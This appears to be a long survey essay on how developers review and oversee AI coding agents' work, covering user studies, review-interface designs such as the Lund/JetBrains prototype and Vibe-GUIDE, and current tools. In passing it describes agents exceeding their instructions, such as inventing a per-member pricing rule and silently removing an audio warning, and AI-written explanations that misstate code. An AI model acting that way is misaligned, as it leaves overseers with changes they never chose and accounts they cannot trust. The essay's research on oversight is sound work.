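A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. But the second figure comes from only six people, and across all tasks it made no difference whether the silent defect came before or after the obvious one.

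The features were short, and failures would have harmed no one. One participant said they would have checked more for a serious task. Professional developers working on their own projects might do better because more is at stake and they know the project. But each task was a single function with written requirements, which is much easier to check than changes to 60 files made from a one-line instruction.

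### What developers say and what they do

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of these, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 63% said they compared the output with the requirements, and 56% said they inspected diffs. Only 38% said they relied on automated tests. These habits sound more careful than the shortcuts in the interviews, but the two groups of developers are different.

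But in the same survey, 61% of the careful reviewers often approved at least one kind of agent action, such as running a risky command or reading a file of passwords, without a close look. Among the other respondents it was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of all respondents, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-written code.

People who say they review carefully may be sincere. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did more than the required checks in 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, and could truthfully have said so. A survey can measure how many people check, but it can't easily show whether their checks would have found the fault.

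For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 real sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. Users corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it in about half of their turns. Yet in 41% of sessions the agent wrote virtually all the code that users saved to the project. Users kept 65% of the agent's lines in those sessions, compared with 56% where person and agent both contributed code. Baumann and colleagues note that the agent's work could have been better in those sessions, or users could have examined it less. The frequent complaints don't show which explanation is right, because users complain only about the problems they notice.

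What developers examine probably depends on what the interface shows them. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for individual actions but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those actions are likely harmless, which partly explains the gap. But developers can also compare a plan with what they wanted, whereas reviewing a long series of commands quickly gets tedious.

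### Negligence or a sensible use of time

A light check can be the right choice. Ignoring the other benefits of reading code, a check is worth its cost when

$$p \, d \, L > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the code contains a certain fault, $d$ is the chance that the check would find it, $L$ is the loss if the fault gets through, and $c$ is the cost of the check.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the team plan lets removed members open documents, and that a careful reading of all 6,000 lines would find this fault half the time. The reading takes about 16 hours. On this fault alone, it pays only if the loss would exceed

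$$\frac{16}{0.05 \times 0.5} = 640 \text{ hours of work}$$

Now suppose the developer spends half an hour removing a test member from a team and trying to open a document as that person. If the test is certain to find the fault, and there is a 5% chance that the fault exists, the test saves time on average when the fault would cause a loss of more than 0.5 / 0.05 = 10 hours. The numbers are invented, and a full reading could find other faults too. Still, the example shows why "review everything" is often bad advice, and why skipping the half-hour test would be hard to defend when customers' private documents are at stake.

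So accepting code after a light check is not necessarily negligence or over-reliance. For a throwaway demo, seeing the code run may be enough evidence. Acceptance becomes over-reliance when the developer treats a check as evidence of something it didn't test. The participants who handed in a feature because the basic checks had passed were over-relying, since the instructions had told them what those checks left out. Unchecked acceptance also occurred in the study of Vibe-GUIDE, a live map of a software project.

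The case for leaving the decision to developers assumes that they can judge both the stakes and the quality of their checks. In the experiment, participants who failed to fix a defect were usually still confident, which casts doubt on their ability to judge their checks. The evidence on stakes is mixed. People in the 12 preliminary interviews said they checked important work more closely. But in Wu and colleagues' survey, for six of seven kinds of agent action, developers of safety-critical systems reported approving the action without close review more often than other developers did. Their workplaces may have other safeguards, and approving an action is different from accepting code. Still, if people reliably became more careful as the stakes rose, one would expect these developers to report doing so less often.

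Individual developers are only partly to blame for skipping checks, because checking takes a lot of time and effort. *Waypoint* (2026) cites one study in which checking took 22.4% of session time, and another in which making it easier to engage with an AI's output reduced over-reliance. A better interface can make a useful check easier and more likely to find the fault, so developers have less reason to skip it.

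### What an interface has to provide

Most participants in the experiment were willing to check, but many didn't know what to check. A reminder to "review carefully" or a box asking whether they were sure would therefore do little. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future tools could explain what a passing check establishes, point out requirements that no check covers, and help people build and interpret tests for those requirements. They did not test any of these ideas.

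For the team plan, the page could show "no test covers a removed member" beside the message that all tests passed, and offer to run that case against a real test database. It should show the expected result next to the actual one, since some participants misread the evidence in front of them. But a person or tool must first identify the missing case. If the same agent lists the requirements, it may leave out removed members there too.

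Developers who take the other shortcuts need similar support. A developer who trusts the plan needs to see where the code departs from it and which decisions were missing from the plan. One who skims needs each claim in the agent's summary linked to the test result or command that supports it, because a fluent explanation is weak evidence. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, poor explanations made programmers more confident than no explanation did. A developer working in an unfamiliar language may need to watch the feature run or ask a colleague who knows the language.

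An interface also has to be selective, because a developer who sees warnings on all 60 files will soon treat them as routine. It could ask the developer to review the access check and the billing rules closely and only glance at the email template. After a correction, it should show which earlier approvals the new edits may have undermined. For example, if the correction changes how the program stores removed members, it should prompt the developer to review billing again, even though the billing code hasn't changed.

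## Reviewing by overview, file and snippet: the Lund and JetBrains design

*Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface meant to show reviewers which parts of an agent's change need close reading. Researchers at Lund University and JetBrains, a company that makes programming editors, designed it with professional developers. The study concerns changes that span several files and are reviewed inside the editor, often by the developer who wrote the agent's instructions.

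### From sticky notes to a prototype

At the first workshop, 17 practitioners wrote down 64 challenges of reviewing AI-generated code, sorted them into four groups (trust, lack of control, quality and user interface), and voted on which groups were dangerous. Trust received 12 of the 17 "dangerous" votes, and lack of control received the other five.

The researchers then sorted the same notes into 12 topics. The most common were broken code, with 13 notes, and "intent misalignment", with eight. The researchers set both aside to concentrate on trust, because they thought these problems were better addressed while the agent generates the code. That choice is debatable, because a reviewer has to catch any such faults that the agent doesn't avoid. The two in the team plan are a broken access check and a pricing decision that nobody asked for. Still, a reviewer who knows where to look has a better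 chance of catching either.

Gullstrand Heander and colleagues call the central problem "trust calibration", which means matching review effort to the risk in each part of a change when the reviewer can't question the author. JetBrains' *Our Framework for Reviewing AI-Generated Code* (2026) explains why agents make this hard. A reviewer usually knows which parts of the code a colleague understands well and which they tend to rush. An agent presents all its code with the same apparent confidence, so the rational response is to read every line, which quickly becomes impossible as changes grow.

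Seven of the 17 practitioners returned for another workshop, where they sketched tools on pre-drawn pictures of an editor and arranged the sketches into a sequence. The researchers looked for ideas that recurred in the sketches, won several votes or stood out in discussion. A professional designer then turned these ideas into a partly interactive prototype.

### Three levels and seven constructs

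The reviewer starts with an overview of the whole change, goes on to assess one file at a time, and finally reads small pieces of code. Seven constructs support these levels:

| Construct | What it is | Main level |
|---|---|---|
| Walk-through | An AI-written tour of the change, with the reasons for it | Overview |
| Risk per file | An estimate of how much a change to this file could affect the system | File |
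| Risk per line | The same estimate for a single line | File |
| Judge | An AI agent's assessment of the code, shown as red, yellow and green lights | File |
| Security cage | Visible limits on what the coding agent may do, and a safe place to run checks on its work | File |
| Chunk | The smallest set of changes, in one or more files, that can go in together without breaking compilation or tests | Snippet |
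| Zooming in and out | Moving between the three levels | All |

At the overview level, the developer of the team plan might see a diagram of the application with billing, document access and the new team features highlighted. If the walk-through mentions that the company will charge per member, the developer could notice at this point that nobody chose that rule. One of the workshop sketches also showed how many tokens, the units of text that models process, the agent had used on each part. A very low count for document access might mean that the agent neglected it or that the change was easy.

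At the file level, the editor guides the developer through the files, showing risk scores and the judge's lights. A change gets a higher risk score if the project's history shows that people have rarely changed that file or line. If nobody had edited `documents/access.py` since the application launched, a change to it would get a high score, while a change to an email template that people edit every month would get a low one. The judge might give the access check a yellow light if it detects the problem. The security cage could show that the agent was free to edit the project but had no access to customers' real documents.

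At the snippet level, the developer reads the change chunk by chunk and can approve each chunk separately. Each chunk links to the matching part of the prompt and to passages in the agent's stated reasoning. For the team plan, the links to the prompt would add little because the prompt was a single instruction.

The definition of a chunk is also a problem here. The access check and the code for removing members both need the new database table, but either can run without the other, and no test covers a removed member. A tool that went only by compilation and tests could therefore put them in separate chunks. The reviewer could then miss the connection between them because of the same missing test that lets the fault through. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues also define chunks more loosely, as changes that share logic or a rationale. That definition should keep the two pieces of code together,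 but it requires a tool that can recognise the shared logic, most likely another language model.

### A survey about an animation

The researchers showed the prototype to a wider group through an online survey. They discarded 54 of the 97 responses as machine-written, based on completion time, similarity between answers, the link respondents had followed, and fragments of prompts left in the text. Nobody has validated this filter, but the researchers published the raw responses so that others can check it.

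The 43 remaining respondents were mostly experienced, and 91% used AI tools at least several times a week. They rated statements about each level from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The snippet level averaged 3.91, the file level 3.69 and the overview 3.50. About 72% said they would use a tool with these features. 63% expected reviewing overall to take less effort than with their current tools, and 52% expected the same for judging whether to trust the code.

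These are mildly favourable opinions of a demonstration. Respondents watched an animation and reviewed no code, so the survey can't show whether the design helps people find faults or saves them time. The researchers had prepared the prototype's AI assessments as fixed text, so respondents couldn't discover that the judge had given a green light to a bug, which is the experience most likely to change their minds. Of the respondents, 35% had taken part in an earlier workshop and might have helped to shape the design they were rating. Even so, only about half expected the tool to make judging trust easier, which is a little surprising because that was its main purpose. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues call the results directional rather than conclusive and recommend a long trial in working teams.

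In written comments, several respondents found the security cage unclear or redundant, because people normally set an agent's permissions before it runs. The researchers kept it because the other six constructs tell the reviewer about the code, not about what the agent might do to the computer. Five respondents wanted to move freely between views instead of following a fixed sequence. Some suggested adding test coverage to the judge's view, which would give the reviewer firmer evidence than a second AI's opinion.

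### When a risk label is wrong

Labelling code as AI-generated affects how long people look at it. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the output of a fictional AI tool. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at a passage when it was labelled this way. The length of their eyes' jumps across the code didn't indicate more thorough reading, and the researchers didn't measure whether participants found more faults. The labels included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used the prompt as background or as a requirement to check the code against. This supports linking chunks of code to prompts, at least when the prompts are detailed.

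Reviewers may look less carefully at any code that has no warning. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 issues in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. The developers did a third of the reviews unaided, started another third from a review by GPT-4, and started the rest from a review that listed every planted issue and that they believed an AI had written.

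| Starting point | Planted issues found (median) | Time (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI review | 50% | 42 minutes |
| GPT-4's review | 50% | 56 minutes |
| A complete review | 100% | 57 minutes |

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. Developers who started from them mostly stayed on the lines GPT-4 had commented on and found few of the issues it had missed. If they kept all of its correct findings, they added about 8 of the remaining 58 percentage points, or roughly one missed issue in seven. This suggests that they searched the unmarked code much less effectively than the unaided reviewers did, although the estimate mixes a mean with a median and GPT-4 may have missed the harder issues.

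Even the complete review, the closest thing in this experiment to a perfect judge, didn't save time. The differences in time weren't statistically significant, but they don't support the survey respondents' hope for less effort. Developers still had to read each comment and check it against the code. But the programs had at most 528 lines, so developers could read all of the code. In a change of 6,000 lines, labels could save many hours by letting the developer skip most of it, but the developer would then miss any faults in the skipped files.

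A simple model shows how accurate the labels must be. Let $s$ be the share of faults that lie in the parts marked as risky. Let $h$ be the chance that a reviewer finds a fault in a part they read closely, and $l$ the chance in a part they only glance at. The reviewer then finds this share of all faults:

$$D = s h + (1 - s)\, l$$

If the same reviewer would find a share $u$ by spreading the same time evenly, the labels improve fault-finding only when

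$$s > \frac{u - l}{h - l}$$

To tell whether a risk label helps, we need to know how many faults it leaves unmarked, which the Lund and JetBrains study did not measure for its risk scores or its judge. As an invented example, suppose a reviewer finds 50% of faults by reading all the code with equal care, 80% by reading closely and 10% by glancing. If the reviewer reads the marked parts closely and glances at the rest, the labels help only when the marked parts contain more than 0.4 / 0.7, or about 57%, of the faults. If they contain only 42%, the reviewer finds 39% overall and would have done better without labels. A real tool should also give more weight to serious faults.

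The scores based on history may be unreliable. The company probably edits `billing/prices.py` whenever it changes its prices, so the file would look safe even though it contains the rule that nobody chose. New files such as `teams/members.py` have no history. Code may also go unchanged for years because it is unimportant. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues note that another review tool, CodeAnt, uses "historical volatility" as a sign of risk. This apparently means that CodeAnt treats frequent change as risky, the opposite of the prototype's rule. Either rule could be sensible, since unfamiliar code and constantly patched code are both easy to get wrong. To choose between them, somebody would have to compare the scores with where faults later turned up.

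Many survey respondents wanted traffic-light colours showing the model's confidence in each chunk. An earlier experiment suggests that these colours would be a poor guide if confidence means the probability the model gave to its own output. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers AI-written code containing errors. Highlighting the words and symbols to which the model had given the lowest probability was no better than highlighting nothing. A model may give a low probability to a function's name because many other names would do, and a high probability to a wrong number.

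In another condition, the researchers highlighted the code that programmers were most likely to edit. This made participants faster and their edits more targeted. But the researchers predicted those edits by watching nine other people correct the same code, which no tool can do for code an agent has just written. The result shows that a good risk signal can help, but not how to get one for new code.

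The judge's verdicts are hard to trust for the same reason as the agent's code: both come from a language model. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend presenting the verdicts as probabilities, so that the reviewer still makes the decision. Models have improved greatly since GPT-4, but missed faults are still a common complaint. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% of respondents said that AI comments failed to catch all the important issues at least half the time.

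Tufano and colleagues recommend showing an AI review only after the person has finished their own. That would prevent the bias but also remove the main benefit of risk labels, which is deciding what to read first. A partial remedy would be to have the developer closely read a few randomly chosen "low-risk" files. If these often contained faults, the developer would know not to rely on the scores.

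### Tours and groups in current tools

Much of the Lund and JetBrains design already exists in separate products, some of which are changing so fast that a careful study might be out of date before it appeared. For example, Amp, a coding agent that began at the code-search company Sourcegraph, introduced a review panel inside the VS Code editor in October 2025 (Sawers, 2025, *Amp adds code review to its agent toolkit*). According to Amp's *Review*, developers selected a range of commits, read an AI summary, and asked for a tour that recommended an order for reading the files. They could also edit the code within the diff. In December, Amp added an agent that scanned the diff for problems.

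Amp then shut down its editor extensions, including the panel, on 5 March 2026. Amp's *The Coding Agent Is Dead* (2026) argued that an editor's sidebar was restricting the newest models. Users can also review changes outside the editor, on a computer or a phone, in the view described in Amp's *Diffs*. This view detects duplicated blocks of code, so removing one condition doesn't make everything around it look new. Sourcegraph's *August 17th updates* (2026) announced its own "guided diff tour" in beta.

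CodeRabbit's grouped view, now called CodeRabbit Explain, is closer to the chunk level. It went live in May 2026, according to CodeRabbit (2026), and is on by default, although the company still labels it a preview. A language model divides the pull request into numbered layers, each meant to be a step that a developer would recognise, with foundations before the code that depends on them. A layer can include files from several folders and keeps code together with its tests. The tool attaches summaries and warnings to specific ranges of lines.

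For the team plan, one layer could contain the access check, the code for removing members and the access tests. Reordering a flat list can't reliably group files this way, but the grouping helps only if the model identifies the files as related. CodeRabbit also warns that the grouping can change when a later review regenerates it, so a developer who has finished the third layer might then find some of its files elsewhere. Files that the project's filters exclude appear in neither the layers nor the file counts, so a developer who reaches the last layer may not have seen the whole pull request.

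GitHub instead recommends dividing the change before the agent writes the code. GitHub's *Turn one giant AI-generated pull request to a reviewable stack* describes stacked pull requests, a series of small changes in which each builds on the one below. It advises developers to plan the layers themselves or with GitHub's Copilot agent, and to make each one quick to read. Developers therefore have a say in where the change is divided. The drawback, as with splitting any change, is that a fault can span two of the parts.

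As of early December 2026, nobody outside these companies appears to have published a test of whether tours or grouped views help people catch more faults. The research on file order makes a benefit plausible, but it doesn't show how reviewers behave when the grouping is wrong. A useful experiment would compare a grouped view with a flat list on changes with planted faults that span several files, including some cases where the grouping separates the relevant files.

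### Reviewing new changes and sending comments back

Other tools help developers review code again after an agent revises it. Tidewave, a coding tool for web applications, added a review pane in April 2026. Its maker, Dashbit, reviews all its agents' code before opening a pull request, and its developers were tired of rereading everything after each correction. Tidewave's *Designing code review for human-agent collaboration* describes how the pane avoids this. The developer marks each "hunk", a block of neighbouring changed lines, as reviewed. If the agent edits that code again, the pane shows only what has changed since the developer reviewed it.

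The developer can review changes while the agent works or after it finishes, and can commit just the reviewed ones. Tidewave's *Latest news* lists reviews of whole branches among September's additions and better tracking of reviewed changes among October's.

Conductor, another tool for working with agents, does something similar for whole files. When a file marked as viewed changes, it returns to the "Ready for review" list, according to Conductor's *Customize prompts, mark files as viewed* (2026). The developer has more to reread than in Tidewave but is more likely to see the surrounding code. Neither method is enough when an edit breaks approved code elsewhere, for example when a fix to the access check breaks billing.

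Tidewave also lets the developer comment on any change and either send the comment to the agent immediately or queue it until the agent finishes its current turn. Queuing avoids interrupting an edit, while an immediate comment can stop the agent from building more code on a mistake. In OpenAI's Codex, the developer attaches comments to lines of the diff, then sends a message telling the agent to act on them. OpenAI says a comment tied to a line usually gets a more precise response than a general instruction. That is plausible for a local mistake, but a comment on one line of the pricing rule could lead the agent to correct only that line.

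The comments also have to reach the agent. In the Google developer forum post *Diff comments seem to be frequently lost and ignored*, wtfrank reported that the command-line agent agy twice proposed the same diff again after receiving comments on it, then searched for the comments and couldn't find them. The person who replied couldn't reproduce the problem, so it may be rare. It would still help for an interface to list each comment beside the edit that addresses it, so the developer can see at once if a comment had no effect.

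### Ordered walkthroughs of a whole project

A walkthrough can also cover code that nobody has reviewed. The programmer Simon Willison had an agent build a small slide-presentation app, published the code, and then realised he didn't know how it worked. In *Linear walkthroughs*, he describes asking a fresh agent to read all six source files and write a document explaining them in order.

He kept the quoted code accurate with Showboat, a tool he had built. The agent gives Showboat a command that extracts the relevant lines from a file, and Showboat runs the command and puts it and its output into the document. Because the agent doesn't retype the code, it can't misquote or invent it, as long as it uses the tool as instructed. The explanations around the code can still be wrong, and the agent chooses which lines to include. In the team plan, a walkthrough could quote the access check perfectly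 and still wrongly claim that it keeps out removed members.

Willison reports learning a lot from the document, but his app was a toy that took about 40 minutes to make. A walkthrough of a large repository could become too long to read, and the agent's next run may make parts of it outdated.

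## A live map of the project: Vibe-GUIDE

Tours and grouped diffs help a developer understand one change. A developer who gives an agent one feature after another also has to keep track of the whole project. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) presents a coding tool that shows a map of the project beside the chat and updates it as the agent works.

### Losing track of a project

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a student team that built software quickly with AI and got stuck in week eight of a course. Simple changes broke things in unexpected places. Nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together, which was a deeper problem than the messy code the students blamed.

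Storey calls this loss of shared understanding "cognitive debt". The idea draws on computer scientist Peter Naur's 1985 argument that programmers build a "theory" of a system by working on it. Writing code, even badly, teaches people something about how it works, which they may not learn by accepting an agent's code. Storey uses the term for a loss across a team, while other researchers call the same loss in one person "comprehension debt".

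Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) measured individuals' loss of comprehension in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*. Their 35 participants wrote one short piece of Java code themselves and produced another with a chat model. The researchers then planted errors in both pieces, and in a third that the participants had never seen, and asked them to find the errors.

| Code | Planted errors found | Average time on the search |
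|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Produced with the chat model | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

The loss was small. Participants who used the model saved about ten minutes, then spent 30 seconds longer looking for errors and found fewer of them. But each task was a single method, and participants had to prompt a fairly weak model and fit its output into the program. An agent leaves the developer much less to do. Oertel and colleagues cite a study of 54 students in which those who built a website with a coding agent remembered much less about their own code than those who used a chatbot.

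For the team plan, the developer may never learn that the program keeps a database row for each removed member. If they later ask the agent to let teams invite guests, they won't know to check what happens when a guest leaves.

### Four requirements for the map

Chou and colleagues drew four design requirements from earlier research:

- **Structural:** the map should show what the software does and how its main parts relate, instead of copying the folders.
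- **Live:** it should change when the code changes and make recent changes visible.
- **Manipulable:** developers should be able to direct the agent by acting on the map.
- **Adaptive:** it should keep an overview while giving more detail about whatever the developer is working on.

Keeping the map live addresses an old problem with software diagrams, which is that people often don't update them. *LLM-based Automated Architecture View Generation* (Sathvika, Dhar and Vaidhyanathan, 2026) cites an analysis of about 15,000 architecture diagrams from open-source projects, which found that 75% were never updated. A developer who relies on an outdated diagram may be worse off than one who has none.

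### How a model draws and updates the map

When a developer opens a project, Vibe-GUIDE sends the project's files to Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a fixed prompt. The model divides the project into functional modules, such as billing, and lists the features in each module and the relationships between modules. It also records which files and functions belong to each element, so that the tool can later locate an edited file on the map.

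The interface maps the software, unlike graphs that show an agent's actions. Each module appears as a card with a plain-language name and a short description, and clicking a card opens numbered bubbles for its features. Arrows between the cards are labelled with verbs such as "drives" or "feeds into", and clicking an arrow shows a one-sentence explanation of how the connection works in the code.

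The prompt specifies at most eight modules so that the overview stays readable at a glance. Eight modules form only 28 pairs, compared with 1,770 for the 60 files of the team plan, so a person could realistically consider every possible connection. The feature bubbles and "Focus Mode" provide more detail. Focus Mode draws a finer map around the modules relevant to a recent request, and the developer can move any of the smaller modules in it onto the main map.

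Modules blink when the agent reads or edits their files. After the agent changes the code, Vibe-GUIDE gives the map-drawing model the updated project and the previous map, and asks it to return unchanged modules as they were. Without that instruction, the model might rename a module for no reason, and the developer would have to learn the map again. The changed parts stay highlighted until the developer's next request, and a separate list shows what the agent added, modified or removed.

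### From a question to an edit

Chou and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented developer, Ana, who takes over an expense tracker she has never opened. The program has a bug that merges two payments of the same amount made on the same day.

1. Ana types a question into the search bar, asking why the program treats the two payments as one.
2. The tool names the module "Duplication & Transfer Detection" and numbers a three-step reading path across the map.
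3. Ana opens the module and selects the relevant feature. A card explains why the payments merge.
4. She describes the fix she wants from within the module. Her selection tells the agent which part of the project she means, and her description tells it what to change.
5. The module blinks while the agent edits the code, then stays highlighted. The chat panel records her request and the agent's file operations.

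Ana could also ask the agent for suggestions. For a later task of improving the budgeting features, it offers five, including one to change nothing. That option is useful because an agent asked for improvements will usually find some.

For the team plan, the map might have an arrow labelled "decides who can open documents" from "Team membership" to "Document access". This would show the connection that the flat list hides and might prompt the developer to ask what happens to removed members. But the arrow would look the same whether or not the access check worked. The developer would still have to think of the question and test the answer.

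### The study of 16 developers

Chou and colleagues randomly assigned eight developers to the full interface and eight to the same interface without the map. Both groups used the same agent to make three changes to Python-Markdown, a program that converts formatted text into web pages. Each change built on the one before and had a 15-minute limit. Developers who finished early spent the remaining time looking at the code.

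They then answered nine questions about the project. The main score, out of 16, covered the features they had just asked the agent to build. The other questions covered a feature they hadn't changed and the order in which parts of the program run.

| Measure | Median with map | Median with chat only | Cliff's delta (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the features built, out of 16 | 6.0 | 5.5 | +0.03 (−0.49 to +0.53) |
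| Understanding of an unmodified feature, out of 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | +0.39 (−0.23 to +0.78) |
| Relationships, all questions, out of 18 | 7.5 | 4.0 | +0.45 (−0.15 to +0.81) |
| Exact code locations, all questions, out of 5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −0.45 (−0.80 to +0.12) |
| Extra minutes on later tasks | 0.4 | 4.5 | −0.80 (−0.95 to −0.37) |

Cliff's delta compares every person in one group with every person in the other:

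$$\delta = \frac{\text{pairs where the map user is higher} - \text{pairs where the chat-only user is higher}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A delta of +1 means that every map user had a higher value than every chat-only user, and 0 means that neither group tended to be higher. With eight people in each group, there are 64 pairs of one map user and one chat-only user, so the main result of +0.03 means that map users came out ahead in about two more pairs than they came out behind. The interval, which is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a large disadvantage to a large advantage, so the study shows neither that the map improved overall understanding nor that it made no difference.

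The groups seemed to understand different things, although each earned 44 points in total on the main score. Map users earned 37 points for relationships between parts of the program and seven for exact locations in the code, while chat-only users earned 27 and 17. The intervals for both differences include zero, so chance could explain them. Chou and colleagues argue that relationships matter more, because a developer can search for a forgotten location but may have to read several files to work out how parts fit together. That seems right for a delocalised fault such as the one in the team plan.

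Participants could also consult their interface during the test, though they couldn't send the agent new instructions, so map users may have read some relationships from the map. Developers would have the map at work too, so the test is a fair measure of its value as a reference. It is weaker evidence that people understand more of the project without the map, which is what cognitive debt is about.

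A language model, Claude Opus 5, scored every answer three times with the answer's group hidden. The three runs agreed on 354 of 368 decisions, so the scoring was consistent, but the model could have made the same mistake in all three runs. No person scored the answers independently. Someone could have checked all the decisions in a day or so, which would have made the results more convincing.

Everyone had passed all the acceptance tests, but both groups earned only about a third of the available points on the main score. So the developers had working features that they mostly couldn't explain, with or without a map.

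The strongest result in favour of the map is that its users' task times rose less after the first task. Chat-only users took a median of 4.5 minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while map users took 0.4 minutes longer, and the interval for the difference between the groups excludes zero. Chou and colleagues suggest that the map helped people carry their understanding from one task to the next.

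That explanation is uncertain. The researchers looked at many measures and hadn't chosen this one in advance. Participants in both groups also described pasting the task straight into the agent, and map users sent only about two requests per task. Much of the time was therefore probably the agent's working time, which can vary between runs for reasons unrelated to the developer's understanding.

Map users trusted the agent slightly less than chat-only users did, with a median score of 17 versus 18 on a scale from 4 to 20. They also reported slightly higher mental demand but less effort. Lower trust could be useful if it leads people to check the agent's work more, but the study doesn't show that it did.

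### Reading the map, typing in the chat

Map users sent 43 of their 47 requests through the chat, and one person made the other four from the map. Another participant said that when a change affected several stages in the diagram, it wasn't clear which to start with, so pasting the task into the chat was easier. The team plan would have the same problem, since it touches billing, emails, settings and document access at once.

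People mostly used the map to inspect the project, with clicks on modules or their details making up 205 of the 241 recorded actions. In about half of the tasks where people used the map, they first turned to it while the agent was working. This is a sensible use of waiting time and could matter more in long runs. But one participant lost track of the agent when it worked independently for long stretches, and another couldn't inspect the map while it rearranged itself after a change.

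The map helped less with review. The agent's work led to 19 map updates that named affected modules. After six of these updates, participants clicked on an affected module before their next request, and after three more they used the search bar to investigate one. After the other ten, they apparently moved on without looking at the affected parts of the map.

All eight map users said they had accepted at least some changes without really checking them. The tasks encouraged this because users could see that tests passed and had nothing at stake. None would have allowed such changes unconditionally in a personal project. Several wanted things the map didn't provide, such as tests hidden from the agent, or diffs.

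A similar tool, *Rasoi*, gives better evidence that a map can expose faults (Sahni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It compares maps from before and after an agent's edit and marks what the agent added, modified or removed. Twelve developers used it on their own projects for a week. One had asked for an Android app to be made "more robust" and noticed a "-1" in the map's legend. The agent had removed an audio warning. Another had asked an agent to split a website's code into modules, saw no new modules on the map, and became suspicious before running the code, which was broken.

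Rasoi's developers found these faults in real work, but the study had no comparison group, so they might also have found them with a diff or a quick test. Ten of the 12 said they felt more confident in their own understanding, and only two said they trusted the agent more. The faults they caught are better evidence than the confidence ratings, since people who miss defects are often confident too.

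### Can a generated map mislead?

A generated map can be wrong, and its tidy appearance may make errors harder to notice. In *The Code of Theseus*, Sas, Mitrović and colleagues (2026) had three language models write design documents for 1,000 repositories and another model rate them from 1 to 5. The best of the three averaged 4.14 for clarity but only 2.65 for whether the relationships between parts were correct. This is a problem for oversight because the main reason to have a map is to see those relationships. The models worked from a list of dependencies and some project files, so Vibe-GUIDE's model, which receives the whole project, may do better. Also, nobody had calibrated the rating model against human judges.

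The explanations attached to the arrows can be wrong too. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, checked what Claude told a user while it built a 21,000-line program. Its explanations of existing mechanisms were 91.1% accurate. If ten arrows each had an explanation with that accuracy, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong explanation would be

$$1 - 0.911^{10} \approx 61\%$$

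This is only a rough guide, because it comes from one project and a different kind of explanation. Still, a developer should expect some errors on a map of this size and may not recognise them. In a study by Kaufman and colleagues, programmers did no better than guessing on incorrect AI-written assertions.

If the arrow in the team plan came with the explanation "only current members can open team documents", the developer might skip the test that would find the fault. Storey warns that generated explanations can make a team appear to understand when it doesn't, which makes cognitive debt harder to detect.

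Software can check part of a map. *When Does the Dependency Graph Help Code-to-Architecture Mapping?* (Jabeen, Ericsson and colleagues, 2026) describes an older technique called reflexion modelling, in which a tool compares the relationships that people intended with the dependencies in the code. It reports which ones match, which exist only in the code, and which are missing from it. The same comparison could flag an arrow on a generated map that has no basis in the code. *Litmus* (2026) similarly uses a second language model to look for modules based on files that don't exist, important files left off the map, and connections that don't match the code's imports.

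These checks would catch an invented connection but not a false description of a real one. Document access does depend on team membership, so the arrow between them would pass. Linking each explanation to the code and test behind it would reduce this risk, as it would for an agent's summary.

### Are eight modules enough for a large repository?

Eight modules may well be enough for a small project, but Chou and colleagues tested their tool on only one such project and make no claim about larger ones. The current version couldn't handle a very large repository because it sends the whole project to the model in a single request. Sas and colleagues report that the source code of Tesseract, a text-recognition program, comes to 2.1 million tokens. A list of its dependencies takes only 88,000 but leaves out most of what the code does.

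Even if the project fitted, a map of eight modules would hide too much detail. The version of Chrome that Jabeen and colleagues studied has 18,343 files, so each module would contain almost 2,300 on average. Highlighting a module that the agent had changed would give the developer very little information. Large changes are also a problem on smaller maps. The team plan might require changes to five of the eight modules, and highlighting all five would leave the developer still largely unsure where to look.

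The obvious solution is to divide each module again. Four rounds of eight-way division would produce 4,096 groups, averaging about 4.5 Chrome files each. *CodeWiki* (Hoang, Le-Anh and colleagues, 2025) uses this general approach to write documentation, splitting modules further when they are too complex to handle in one pass. Language-model judges compared the results with points drawn from each project's official documentation. CodeWiki scored higher on average than DeepWiki, a commercial tool, but lower on a C project of 1.4 million lines (64% against 69%). It also scored lower on a C++ project of 184,000 lines, so the programming language may have been as much of a problem as the size. These scores measure how much the documentation covers, not whether it helps people oversee an agent.

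Dividing the map also causes one of the same problems as splitting pull requests. If the access check and the code for removing members are in different branches of the map, a developer looking closely at one won't see the other. The connection between them may appear only as an arrow at the top of the map, several levels above the code.

Developers may need different maps for different questions. One of Rasoi's users was moving a project from one database service to another and wanted to see which functions still used the old one. A physicist wanted to trace how changing one part of a simulation would affect later calculations. More levels of the same general map might not help either of them. For the team plan, a useful map might start from the code that removes a member and show everything that relies on membership, however far apart the files are. Focus Mode is a step in this direction,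 but participants in the study rarely used it.

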